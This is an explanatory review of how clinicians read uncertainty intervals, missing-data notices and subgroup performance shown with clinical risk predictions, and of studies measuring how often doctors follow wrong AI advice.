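# How clinicians interpret uncertainty and subgroup-performance information shown with clinical predictions

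## What information comes attached to a clinical prediction?

A clinical prediction tool is software that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will have some outcome. Many displays show this probability as a percentage. For example, general practitioners in the UK use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and so decide who might need a statin (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). Other tools run in the background of a hospital's electronic records. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, developed eCARTv5 for patients on ordinary wards. It computes a new score each time an observation enters the record, using 97 inputs to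 predict whether the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

Most tools show the estimate alone, but three kinds of information can accompany it. Uncertainty information describes how certain the estimate is. Data-completeness information covers whether any inputs were missing or old and whether the software filled the gaps. Subgroup performance is the model's accuracy or calibration in separate groups of patients, for instance by age, sex or ethnicity. Any of these can appear on the screen as a caveat, which is worth showing only if it helps clinicians make better decisions.

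*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that no truly individual risk exists. A predicted risk of 16% means that about 16 in 100 people with the same values on the model's inputs have the outcome. Adding another input places the patient in a different group, with a different risk.

### From a risk estimate to a flag

A decision threshold turns the probability into a prompt to act, because the tool raises a flag only when the probability is at or above the threshold. Choosing the threshold is a clinical question because it depends on the harm (H) of intervening in a patient who did not need it and the benefit (B) of intervening in a patient who did. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) explain that if the model's probabilities are correct, the threshold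 with the best expected outcome is H / (H + B). In their example, a model for ovarian cancer, they put the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5 and the benefit of a necessary one at 80 (both in percentage points of severe illness or death), which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the values behind a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that a surgeon who uses a 10% threshold accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one. At a 20% threshold, the surgeon accepts up to four.

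Several measures describe how a tool performs at a given threshold. Take an invented group of 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 deteriorate:

| | Deteriorates | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| No flag | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the tool flags (25 of 50, or 50%). Specificity is the share of stable patients that it does not flag (875 of 950, or 92%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate (25 of 100, or 25%).

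All of these measures change with the threshold, so a model has no single sensitivity, as Wynants and colleagues stress. In past admissions to 21 hospitals, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0% at scores of 93 or more. At scores of 97 or more, sensitivity fell to 38.6% and positive predictive value rose to 14.2%. The scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages of risk. One of the paper's authors works for AgileMD, which sells the tool. Performance also differs between tools. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six ward scores in 362,926 hospital stays in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. With most thresholds set to give a sensitivity of about 50%, positive predictive value ranged from 6.3% to 17.3%. They warn that staff are likely to ignore a tool with many false alarms, and that a tool that misses deterioration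 may give a false sense of security, but they measured neither effect.

A 20% risk threshold works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks agree with observed frequencies. Of patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues remark that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would not change the usual measures of ranking, but even patients at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give a real case in *Calibration*. Two models of cardiovascular risk ranked British patients about equally well, but one of them, NICE Framingham, overestimated risk. At a 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

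### How firm the estimate is

Even in a well-calibrated model, one patient's 16% risk estimate may be based on thousands of similar patients and another patient's 16% on a handful. An uncertainty interval shows this difference. It is a range around the estimate, and it usually shows how far the estimate could move if the developers had built the same model on another sample of patients from the same population. The web page for CRASH, a model for patients with traumatic brain injury, displays one. In an example from Riley and colleagues, it gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%.

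Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) make the same distinction for machine learning in *Second opinion needed*. They drew 1,000 random resamples of a public heart disease dataset, trained a model on each, and compared the resulting risk estimates for two patients. With the full dataset, the patients' estimated risks were similar, at 55% and 65%. Across the resamples, however, the estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. Kompa and colleagues would want more information about the second patient before anyone made a decision, a need that the two percentages alone would not show.

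A confidence score is a number or label for how certain a model's output is. The simplest version uses the predicted probability, so that values near 0 or 1 count as confident and values near 0.5 as unconfident. For a patient with a 16% risk of deterioration, the software could then display "no deterioration, 84% confidence". The 84% is 100% minus the 16% risk, so it gives no information about the width of the interval. It matches how often the model is right only if the model is well calibrated.

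Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because patients with the same model inputs can have different outcomes. Even if a predicted risk of 16% is exactly right, nobody knows whether this patient will be among the 16 in 100 who have the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, for instance about patients unlike those in its development data. An interval around the prediction describes epistemic uncertainty, so aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the interval is very narrow.

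A conventional interval around a prediction usually does not describe all of the epistemic uncertainty either. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to predict ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the training sample, the modelling method, how tumours were measured and missing values handled, and the hospital that supplied the data. They then repeated this with larger training samples. When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the span was 46 points with 400 patients and still 39 with 10,000. The large samples were synthetic, and the results may not hold for other clinical problems. Still, a conventional interval reflects only variation in the sample, so a narrow one is weak evidence that another competent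 team would have arrived at a similar number.

Software can also abstain when it is too uncertain, which is called selective prediction. One rule that Kompa and colleagues describe assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to a wrong one, and something in between, such as 0.1, to an abstention. With a penalty of 0.1, the software abstains whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. It would abstain for a patient at 16%, since a prediction of "no deterioration" has a 16% chance of being wrong. (This simple rule treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas a threshold of 20% implies that a missed case is worse.) Kompa and colleagues say the software can still show its output when it abstains, because the purpose is to get a human to look again. They expect such tools to earn physicians' trust, but their paper reports no test with clinicians.

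### Missing inputs and uneven performance

A data-completeness notice shows clinicians that some of a patient's data were missing and that the tool applied its rule for handling gaps. Every tool has such a rule. If a current value is missing, eCARTv5 uses the most recent earlier one. For lactate and blood gases, it does so for only 24 hours and then treats the value as missing, because these results change quickly and clinicians tend to order them only for patients who are already getting worse. Other models use imputation, estimating the missing value from the patient's other data. Barreñada and colleagues did this for a blood marker that was missing from 31% of their patients' records.

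Measurements of lactate, a marker of poor blood supply to the tissues, are likely to be missing. *Mind the Gap*, an article on wearable lactate and glucose monitors, reports that on an ordinary ward somebody must order the test, find a colleague who can draw the blood and send the sample to the laboratory. The result can take several hours.

Subgroup performance figures come from validation studies. Churpek and colleagues report, for each group, the probability that eCARTv5 ranks a case that deteriorates above one that does not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It was 0.844 for women and 0.824 for men, and 0.861 for the youngest adults and 0.822 for ages 65 to 78. These gaps are small, but they are differences in ranking. A nurse whose patient was not flagged would learn more from the model's sensitivity in that patient's group, which is the share of deteriorating cases it flags at the threshold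 in use. An equity caveat is a warning that a model performs worse, or has had little testing, in a group of patients.

An interval or a notice about a missing lactate describes one prediction and naturally belongs beside the estimate. Sensitivity in a group describes the model and is the same for every member of the group. It usually appears on a model label, a short document on the model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, treats calibration, performance across groups and behaviour on unfamiliar data as separate promises, each with its own evidence, and a model can meet one while failing another. Some information shown with a single prediction also describes performance across patients. Conformal prediction, for example, gives each patient a set of possible answers and guarantees that the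 set contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. Although the set appears next to one patient's name, Kompa and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds on average over patients and not for each patient separately.

### One patient at 16%

In a hypothetical example, a tool puts a general-ward patient's risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours at 16%, with an interval from 9% to 27%. The tool's threshold is 20%, so it raises no flag. The patient had no lactate result, so the software filled in a value. The model also has lower sensitivity in this patient's group than in others.

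Without the caveats, the only question is whether 16% is high enough to act on. It is below the threshold, which reflects the view that one justified alarm is worth at most four false ones.

The interval includes the 20% threshold, so a model developed on another sample might well have flagged this patient. The best estimate of the risk is still 16%, and the interval includes 9% as well as 27%. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the uncertainty distribution falls on each side of the threshold and gathering more information if the result is inconclusive.

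When the software has filled in a missing lactate value, a blood test can supply the real one so that the estimate can be recalculated. The interval shown with the original estimate may not account for the uncertainty in the filled-in value. That depends on whether the developers' method treated the value as uncertain or as an ordinary measurement.

Lower sensitivity in the patient's group affects how to interpret the missing flag more than how to interpret the 16%. The tool misses a larger share of the patients in this group who go on to deteriorate, so the absence of a flag is less reassuring, and no blood test will change that. The three caveats call for different responses, which a clinician would miss by treating them all as one general warning to trust the number less.

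Automation bias is a clinician's tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a nurse might see this patient become confused and breathless but wait because the tool hasn't flagged the patient. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

### What has to happen for a caveat to help

A caveat helps this patient only if a clinician sees it, understands it, judges it relevant, and makes a better decision because of it. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, similarly divide the use of AI into deciding whether to consult a tool, how to engage with it, how to interpret the output, and whether to act. They write mainly about language models, but the use of a risk score can go wrong at as many points. Clinicians may never click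 through to the lactate notice. A doctor may misread "9% to 27%" as the range of risks among the patients on the ward. Another may understand the interval but conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it doesn't matter for a patient who looks well.

A caveat can change a decision without improving it. Suppose the doctor orders the lactate, it comes back normal, and the time this took delayed care for a sicker patient in the next bay. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), a review of prediction in joint replacement, similarly says that an accurate prediction does not necessarily improve care unless it changes a decision, prevents an error or has some other practical benefit. The losses at each step also multiply. If four in five clinicians got through each of the four steps, only about two in five would get through them all (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). A survey in which nearly all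 of them asked for intervals would not reveal these losses.

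## Do clinicians understand probabilities and intervals?

The ward patient's predicted risk is 16%, with an interval from 9% to 27%. A clinician who reads this correctly understands that about 16 in 100 similar patients would have the outcome, and that the interval indicates how much the estimate might have differed if the model had been developed on other data.

A doctor might easily misread the interval as the spread of risks among patients on the ward, or as the range over which this patient's risk varies during the day. Either way, the doctor mistakes a fact about the model for a fact about patients, and misses how much data the 16% is based on.

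Even a percentage on its own can be ambiguous. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a December 2024 preprint by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviews 130 tools in clinical or public use. One of them, BASH-GN, estimates the risk of obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. For one set of inputs, its web page showed "30.9%" and "low risk". Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that episodes fill 31% of the patient's sleep. A sentence beginning "out of 100 similar patients" would make the meaning clear, but few tools include one. Of the tools reviewed, 68 gave a bare probability, and Gray and colleagues cite only six that put an interval around a probability or score. Most clinicians have therefore had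 little practice with such intervals.

### What should an interval change?

Riley and colleagues want developers to report the uncertainty of every model's predictions, partly so that people can judge a model before anyone uses it at the bedside. They built two models of 30-day mortality after a heart attack by the same method, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. For one person, the model built from 500 patients gave a risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A hospital choosing a model, or a reviewer appraising one, would want to know that the interval was so wide. Wide intervals can also show that a model has little information about a particular group. They cite a study of patients starting chemotherapy in which predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

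Their other reasons are that, for an individual patient, an interval gives a fuller picture than a single number, may prompt the doctor to gather more information, and helps the doctor explain how sure the estimate is if the patient asks.

A serious objection from decision theory is that, at least when a clinician has to act or not act at a fixed threshold, the choice depends only on the expected risk, which is the average over the whole uncertainty distribution. In line with the 20% threshold, let the harm of an unnecessary intervention be 1 and the benefit of a necessary one be 4. At a risk of p, the average gain from acting is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. At 16% this is −0.2, so the clinician should not act. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 9% or 23%, the gains are −0.55 and +0.15, which also average −0.2. Because the gain is a straight line in p, every distribution with a mean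 of 16% gives the same answer, however wide it is.

Riley and colleagues don't dispute this, but they add that the expected risk may differ from the risk displayed. Their example is a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The usual method, which puts his details into a single fitted equation, gives 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. The mean of his uncertainty distribution is 4.7%, which would lead him to decline. Such reversals are most likely when the estimate is close to the threshold and the distribution is heavily skewed. The example gives developers a good reason to calculate the uncertainty but a weaker reason to display it, because software that showed 4.7% would also lead him to decline, without an interval.

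Clinicians can usually seek more information instead of deciding immediately whether to act, and low confidence in a decision is a reason to do so. Vickers and colleagues (2023), quoted by Riley and colleagues, write that "decision analysis tells us which decision to make for now" but that one may also want to know how confident to be in that decision.

Finding out more about the ward patient's risk would bring little benefit on average, even though an interval that crosses the 20% threshold looks alarming. If the uncertainty distribution is bell-shaped on the log-odds scale, as it often roughly is, about a fifth of it lies above the threshold. A doctor who learned the exact risk would act in that fifth of cases, but most of those risks are only just above 20%, where acting brings little gain. Averaged over the whole distribution, the gain is about 4% of the harm of one unnecessary intervention.

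A blood test could be worth far more than knowing the exact risk. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients like this one have a raised lactate, and 40% of those 20 deteriorate, compared with 10% of the other 80. The overall risk is still 16%. If every patient were tested, the doctor would act on the 20, with an average gain of 1 for each, or 0.2 per patient tested. That is about five times the value of knowing the exact risk, and the test's value would be the same if the interval ran from 15% to 17%. The interval reflects the limits of the development data, and only more of that data would narrow it, whereas the test adds a fact about the patient. An interval is therefore a rather poor guide to whether a test is worth ordering.

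The interval is a better guide to how much weight to give the model against other evidence. A nurse's judgement that a patient looks unwell should count for more when the model's interval is 9% to 27% than when it is 15% to 17%. Staff can only use the interval this way if they know roughly what it means.

The case for telling patients about uncertainty is more mixed. Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. A representative of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and thought that an interval might have led to different treatment, but doubted that it would matter where only one treatment was available. Riley and colleagues also report concerns that such information may raise anxiety and lower trust, and they do not recommend giving it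 to every patient by default.

Riley and colleagues expect people to respond differently to the same interval. If a prostate cancer risk is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, a man of 85 with several other illnesses might be content to do nothing further, while a healthy man of 40 might ask for more tests. The younger man has time for those tests, but on a ward, where a decision is due within hours, there is less to discuss. The objection therefore seems right about the immediate choice at a threshold, while Riley and colleagues seem right about choosing models, weighing them against other evidence, and decisions that can wait.

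### Base rates

Most of the evidence on whether clinicians understand probabilities comes from diagnostic tests. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies published up to September 2013 in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* In the four studies that asked participants to identify the definition of sensitivity or specificity, by multiple choice or from a research report, large majorities chose correctly (76% to 88% for sensitivity). Using measures of test accuracy was much harder. Thirteen studies told participants how common a disease was and how accurate a test for it was, then asked for the probability of disease after a test result. The share who answered correctly ranged from 0% to 61%.

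Most errors after a positive result were overestimates, which is what clinicians would produce if they gave too little weight to how common the condition was before the test (base-rate neglect). In one mammography scenario from the review, the probability that a woman has breast cancer is 1%. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% if she has cancer and 10% if she does not. Many people would first guess that a woman with a positive mammogram has about an 80% chance of having cancer.

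The same facts are easier to use as natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also have a positive mammogram. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7%. The 80% is the share of women with cancer who test positive. In all five studies that Whiting and colleagues found on the subject, health professionals estimated probabilities more accurately from natural frequencies than from percentages.

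Participants also misinterpreted negative results, and in one study 56% thought the disease more likely after a negative result than before it. Clinical experience did not reliably improve accuracy. Two studies found no difference between students and qualified doctors, and in another, newly qualified doctors did better than experienced ones (29% correct against 15%). Whiting and colleagues had no accepted tool for rating the quality of such studies. The tasks also differed too much for a pooled figure, so the range from 0% to 61% mostly shows how much performance depends on the question asked.

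A well-calibrated risk estimate removes part of this problem because it already includes the base rate, so clinicians don't have to work out the 16% by hand. The problem returns when a tool shows only a flag, because a flag is a positive test result. A nurse who remembers that the invented tool in the previous section has a specificity of 92% might think a flagged patient is almost certain to deteriorate, but only 25% of flagged patients do.

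It also returns when a doctor learns something new and has to revise the estimate. If the patient becomes confused, the doctor must judge how far to move from the starting estimate of 16%. If the new finding is already among the model's inputs, as a fast pulse might be, raising the estimate because of it counts the same evidence twice, a risk that ordinary test questions do not contain.

### A trial of four formats

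A better presentation can help. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) showed this in a randomised trial with 874 doctors, mostly in the UK. The trial used an invented disease, Green syndrome, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The doctors read about a patient who had a 50% probability of having the disease and then tested positive on a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. They had to give the new probability and decide whether to treat her, leave her untreated or order a brain biopsy.

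In natural frequencies, 500 of 1,000 such patients have the syndrome, and 300 of them test positive. Of the 500 without it, 50 test positive. So 300 of the 350 patients who test positive have the syndrome, or 86%. The researchers counted answers within one percentage point of this as correct.

All four groups received a short text with the test's accuracy, and three also received a graphical aid. The nomogram has three scales, and the doctor draws a straight line from the starting probability through the likelihood ratio (a measure of how strongly the result should change the probability) to the new probability on the third scale. The probability-modifying plot has a curve for each test result, from which the doctor reads the new probability. The frequency tree shows the counts for 1,000 patients.

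| Format | Doctors with the correct probability |
|---|---|
| Text and probability-modifying plot | 87 of 218 (39.9%) |
| Text and natural frequency tree | 73 of 207 (35.3%) |
| Text and nomogram | 50 of 194 (25.8%) |
| Text only | 30 of 255 (11.8%) |

The best format more than tripled the share of correct answers, but most doctors who used it still got the answer wrong. The tree group's answers show where some of them may have made their mistake. In this group, 84% correctly read from the tree that 300 patients with a positive result had the syndrome. Far fewer gave the right probability, which also requires adding the 50 false positives to the 300 and dividing 300 by the total. This is a reason for software to do the last calculation itself.

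The format also affected whether doctors said they would treat. The odds of choosing to treat were 1.49 times as high with the plot as with text alone (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.16) and 1.43 times as high with the tree (0.98 to 2.08). When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for the probability each doctor had given, the odds ratios fell to 0.99 for the plot and 1.28 for the tree. This suggests that the plot worked by changing what doctors believed about Debbie's risk, though the evidence is less clear for the tree.

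More treatment was not necessarily better, because the trial defined a correct probability but not a correct choice, which would depend on the harms of the treatment and of the biopsy. It also started from a probability of 50%, where neglecting the base rate causes much smaller errors than at 1%. The volunteers came from an online network for doctors and worked on a fictitious case without time pressure. Despite these limitations, the trial is useful evidence that a display can change a stated decision by improving an estimate.

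### Survival estimates for oncologists

A better estimate does not always have that effect. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 US oncologists read three cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, they estimated life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss advance care planning (the patient's wishes for future treatment). They then saw one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

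The sentence took one of three forms, in random order across the cases. An absolute prediction gave a range, such as a life expectancy of 18 to 24 months. A relative prediction described the patient's prognosis compared with the oncologist's other patients, for example as poor. The third form combined the two. Parikh and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it came within 33% of a reference figure, which they took from a published prognostic index and adjusted after advice from lung cancer specialists.

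Before the oncologists saw any prediction, 54.9% of their estimates were accurate. Accuracy was 82.3% with the absolute prediction, 88.2% with both forms and 56.8% with the relative prediction alone. The relative prediction probably helped little because a label such as "poor prognosis" doesn't tell an oncologist how many months to estimate.

The gain from the absolute prediction shows that oncologists used the algorithm's estimate, but not that they could tell a good estimate from a bad one, because the researchers had centred every range on the reference figure. For the patient whose range was 18 to 24 months, the reference was 21 months and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so an oncologist could succeed by copying any number from the range.

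After seeing the prediction, the oncologists changed only 1.3% of their recommendations on advance care planning and 0.7% of those on palliative care. They had limited room to change, as they had already recommended care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Guidelines support both for every patient in the study, whatever the exact prognosis. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have stuck to their first answers, or that the new estimates did not cross their decision thresholds. The second explanation fits the decision theory above, in which a more accurate estimate should not change the decision if it stays on the same side of the threshold.

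The oncologists were not asked how they interpreted "18 to 24 months." The range could describe the uncertainty around average survival for similar patients, or the period in which this patient would probably die. Individual survival varies over a much wider span than six months, so an oncologist who took the second meaning would be far too confident about when the patient would die, but would still have scored as accurate.

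### Reading the interval itself

Very few studies have directly tested whether clinicians understand an interval around one patient's prediction. Whiting and colleagues tabulate measures including sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, but not intervals. Neither Ben-Shlomo and colleagues nor Parikh and colleagues tested understanding of these intervals. It is therefore not known how often clinicians mistake an interval for the range of risks or outcomes across patients. A simple test would be to show clinicians "16%, 9% to 27%" and ask them to choose between the correct reading and the wrong ones.

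Some indirect evidence suggests that readers skip statistical uncertainty altogether. *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers* examined how people read a systematic review of diagnostic accuracy and asked them to report its main points as if to a policy committee. Readers with little experience of such reviews often left out the uncertainty in the results. Clinicians who knew little about research methods tended to drop the caveats and turn the findings into plainer statements with clear implications for practice. The study was small and qualitative, and a long review is very different from a risk display. Still, clinicians could also turn hedged results into firm ones on a ward, where they have less time to read.

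In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) developed a system that predicts urinary infections in older people using motion and door sensors in their homes. They asked 42 nurses to rate three kinds of plot: a prediction alone, a prediction with a "naive" interval, and a prediction with an interval calibrated by a form of conformal prediction. The nurses used a seven-point scale to rate six qualities, including clarity, trustworthiness and likely influence on decisions. They were divided over the prediction alone, mostly negative about the naive intervals and mostly positive about the calibrated ones.

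This survey asked for opinions and did not test understanding, so a nurse who misread the plot could still give it the highest rating for clarity. Self-assessment is an unreliable substitute for a test here. In one study that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and predictive value, but only one could define any of them when interviewed.

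The two kinds of interval also differed in width, which weakens the comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the naive intervals were 0.60 wide on average and the calibrated ones 0.20. The nurses may simply have preferred narrow intervals, and one wrote that a smaller range would make them more inclined to use the tool. If clinicians in general prefer narrow intervals, developers have an incentive to show intervals that are too narrow.

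The calibrated interval also measures something different from what a nurse would expect. The method assigns the value 0.25 to days without an infection and 0.75 to days with one, and guarantees how often the interval contains that assigned value. The published formula builds the interval around 0.75 when the predicted probability is 0.5 or more and around 0.25 otherwise, so patients at 55% and 95% would get the same band. One nurse asked for the indicator to sit at the far left or right when the system was completely certain. Ugwu and colleagues took the comment as support for their aim of clear intervals, but a narrow band around 0.25 or 0.75 can never sit at either end. The nurses gave this interval their best ratings for clarity and trust, although, as defined, it could not show how firm the estimate for a particular patient was.

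## How often do clinicians follow a prediction that is wrong?

A clinician who understands an estimate of 16% can still give it too much or too little weight. A caveat is mainly meant to stop clinicians from following a tool when it is wrong, so its value depends on how often they do that and on how often the caveat would lead them to reject correct advice.

### Two rates

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. When a clinician and a tool agree, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the tool. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to answer alone first, show them the tool's answer, and look at the cases where the two differ. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for such cases, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas. In words, they are:

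- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the tool right, the share in which the clinician switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the clinician was first right and the tool wrong, the share in which the clinician held firm.

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. A clinician who always follows the tool has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, while one who always ignores it has 0% and 100%.

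A caveat can make doctors less likely to follow a tool's wrong predictions, but also less likely to follow its correct ones. Suppose doctors judge whether each of several hundred patients will deteriorate, then see a tool's prediction. In 60 cases the doctor is wrong and the tool is right, and in 20 the reverse is true. The hospital then adds a general warning that the tool's predictions are uncertain.

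| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor first wrong, tool right (60 cases): doctor switches | 36 (60%) | 24 (40%) |
| Doctor first right, tool wrong (20 cases): doctor holds firm | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) |
| Right final answers in these 80 cases | 50 | 42 |

The warning saves four right answers and loses twelve corrections. With a worse tool, for which the 60 and the 20 changed places, it would save twelve and lose four. A warning that makes doctors equally wary of everything the tool produces is useful only if the tool is usually the one in error when they disagree. A caveat that appears mostly on wrong predictions could do much better, because doctors would have little reason to distrust the right ones. (The count treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed deterioration is worse than a false alarm, the balance changes.)

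*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared people who saw different explanations of an AI system's advice and found a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on the model's input features, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

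### The experiments of 2021

Two experiments published in 2021 showed that doctors readily accept wrong advice, though neither reported these rates. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine on eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of those cases, as did 42% of the other physicians. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy, so what doctors say about a tool is a weak guide to whether they will follow it.

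No group in this experiment worked without advice, so some of the doctors who gave wrong diagnoses would have been wrong anyway. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 2021) avoided that problem by asking 50 general practitioners in the UK to diagnose ten skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI tool's output. Correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% on five everyday lesions, where the tool was right, and fell from 46% to 22% on the two lesions where it was wrong. Only 10% of the doctors met the researchers' criterion for resisting the wrong diagnoses.

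These figures put limits on the two rates. In the 100 decisions where the advice was wrong, the doctors were right 46 times before seeing it and 22 times afterwards, so relative self-reliance was at most 22 in 46, or 48%. On the everyday lesions, they started with 66 wrong answers in 250 and ended with 33, so they corrected at least half of their errors. This was a small pilot with mostly inexperienced doctors, who knew that no real patient was involved.

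Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that wrong advice also lowered accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' trial of systematically biased models.

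### Answers with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system in which a language model answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, making 736 decisions in all. After each answer, the physician saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and then kept or changed the original choice.

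Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they used CORA. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of this gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time. Relative AI reliance was 64.3%. Relative self-reliance was 64.6%, which means that when physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer about a third of the time.

Both rates varied greatly with what the physicians thought of the citations:

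| Physician's judgement | Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched | Physician first right, CORA wrong: held firm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations, so we cannot conclude that supportive citations caused physicians to drop right answers. CORA's answers always came with cited passages, and the table groups decisions by whether each physician judged that the passages supported the answer. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the passage generously and then switched, in which case the citation had little effect on the decision. The researchers told participants to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, but people may not be able to do this. The 35% figure is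 also based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or merely concern the same topic.

It was reasonable to trust CORA's answers more when the citations seemed to support them. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority saw support, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But physicians couldn't distinguish wrong answers that seemed supported from right ones, and they trusted both more.

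The same problem would arise with any signal of credibility. A high confidence score, a narrow interval or the absence of a missing-data notice may be a good reason to trust a prediction. Some predictions with these signs will still be wrong, and a clinician may accept an error they would otherwise have caught. Chanda and colleagues expect their finding to extend to confidence scores, but they tested only citations.

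### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

The general practitioners and the dermatology physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the tool's. But on a hospital ward, a risk score is often on the screen before anyone has examined the patient.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked for up to three diagnoses each time. They randomised whether physicians saw the AI output from the start or only after answering alone. Those who saw it from the start then reconsidered with it hidden. The physicians saw one of four kinds of output: a bare prediction with a confidence figure, a heatmap of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or an explanation by a language model.

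Showing the AI output first made no clear difference to final accuracy. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so a moderate effect is still possible. The order did seem to affect deference. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if all their right answers came on cases where the AI was right. Among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI output came first. Xu calls this "a form of automation bias" in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

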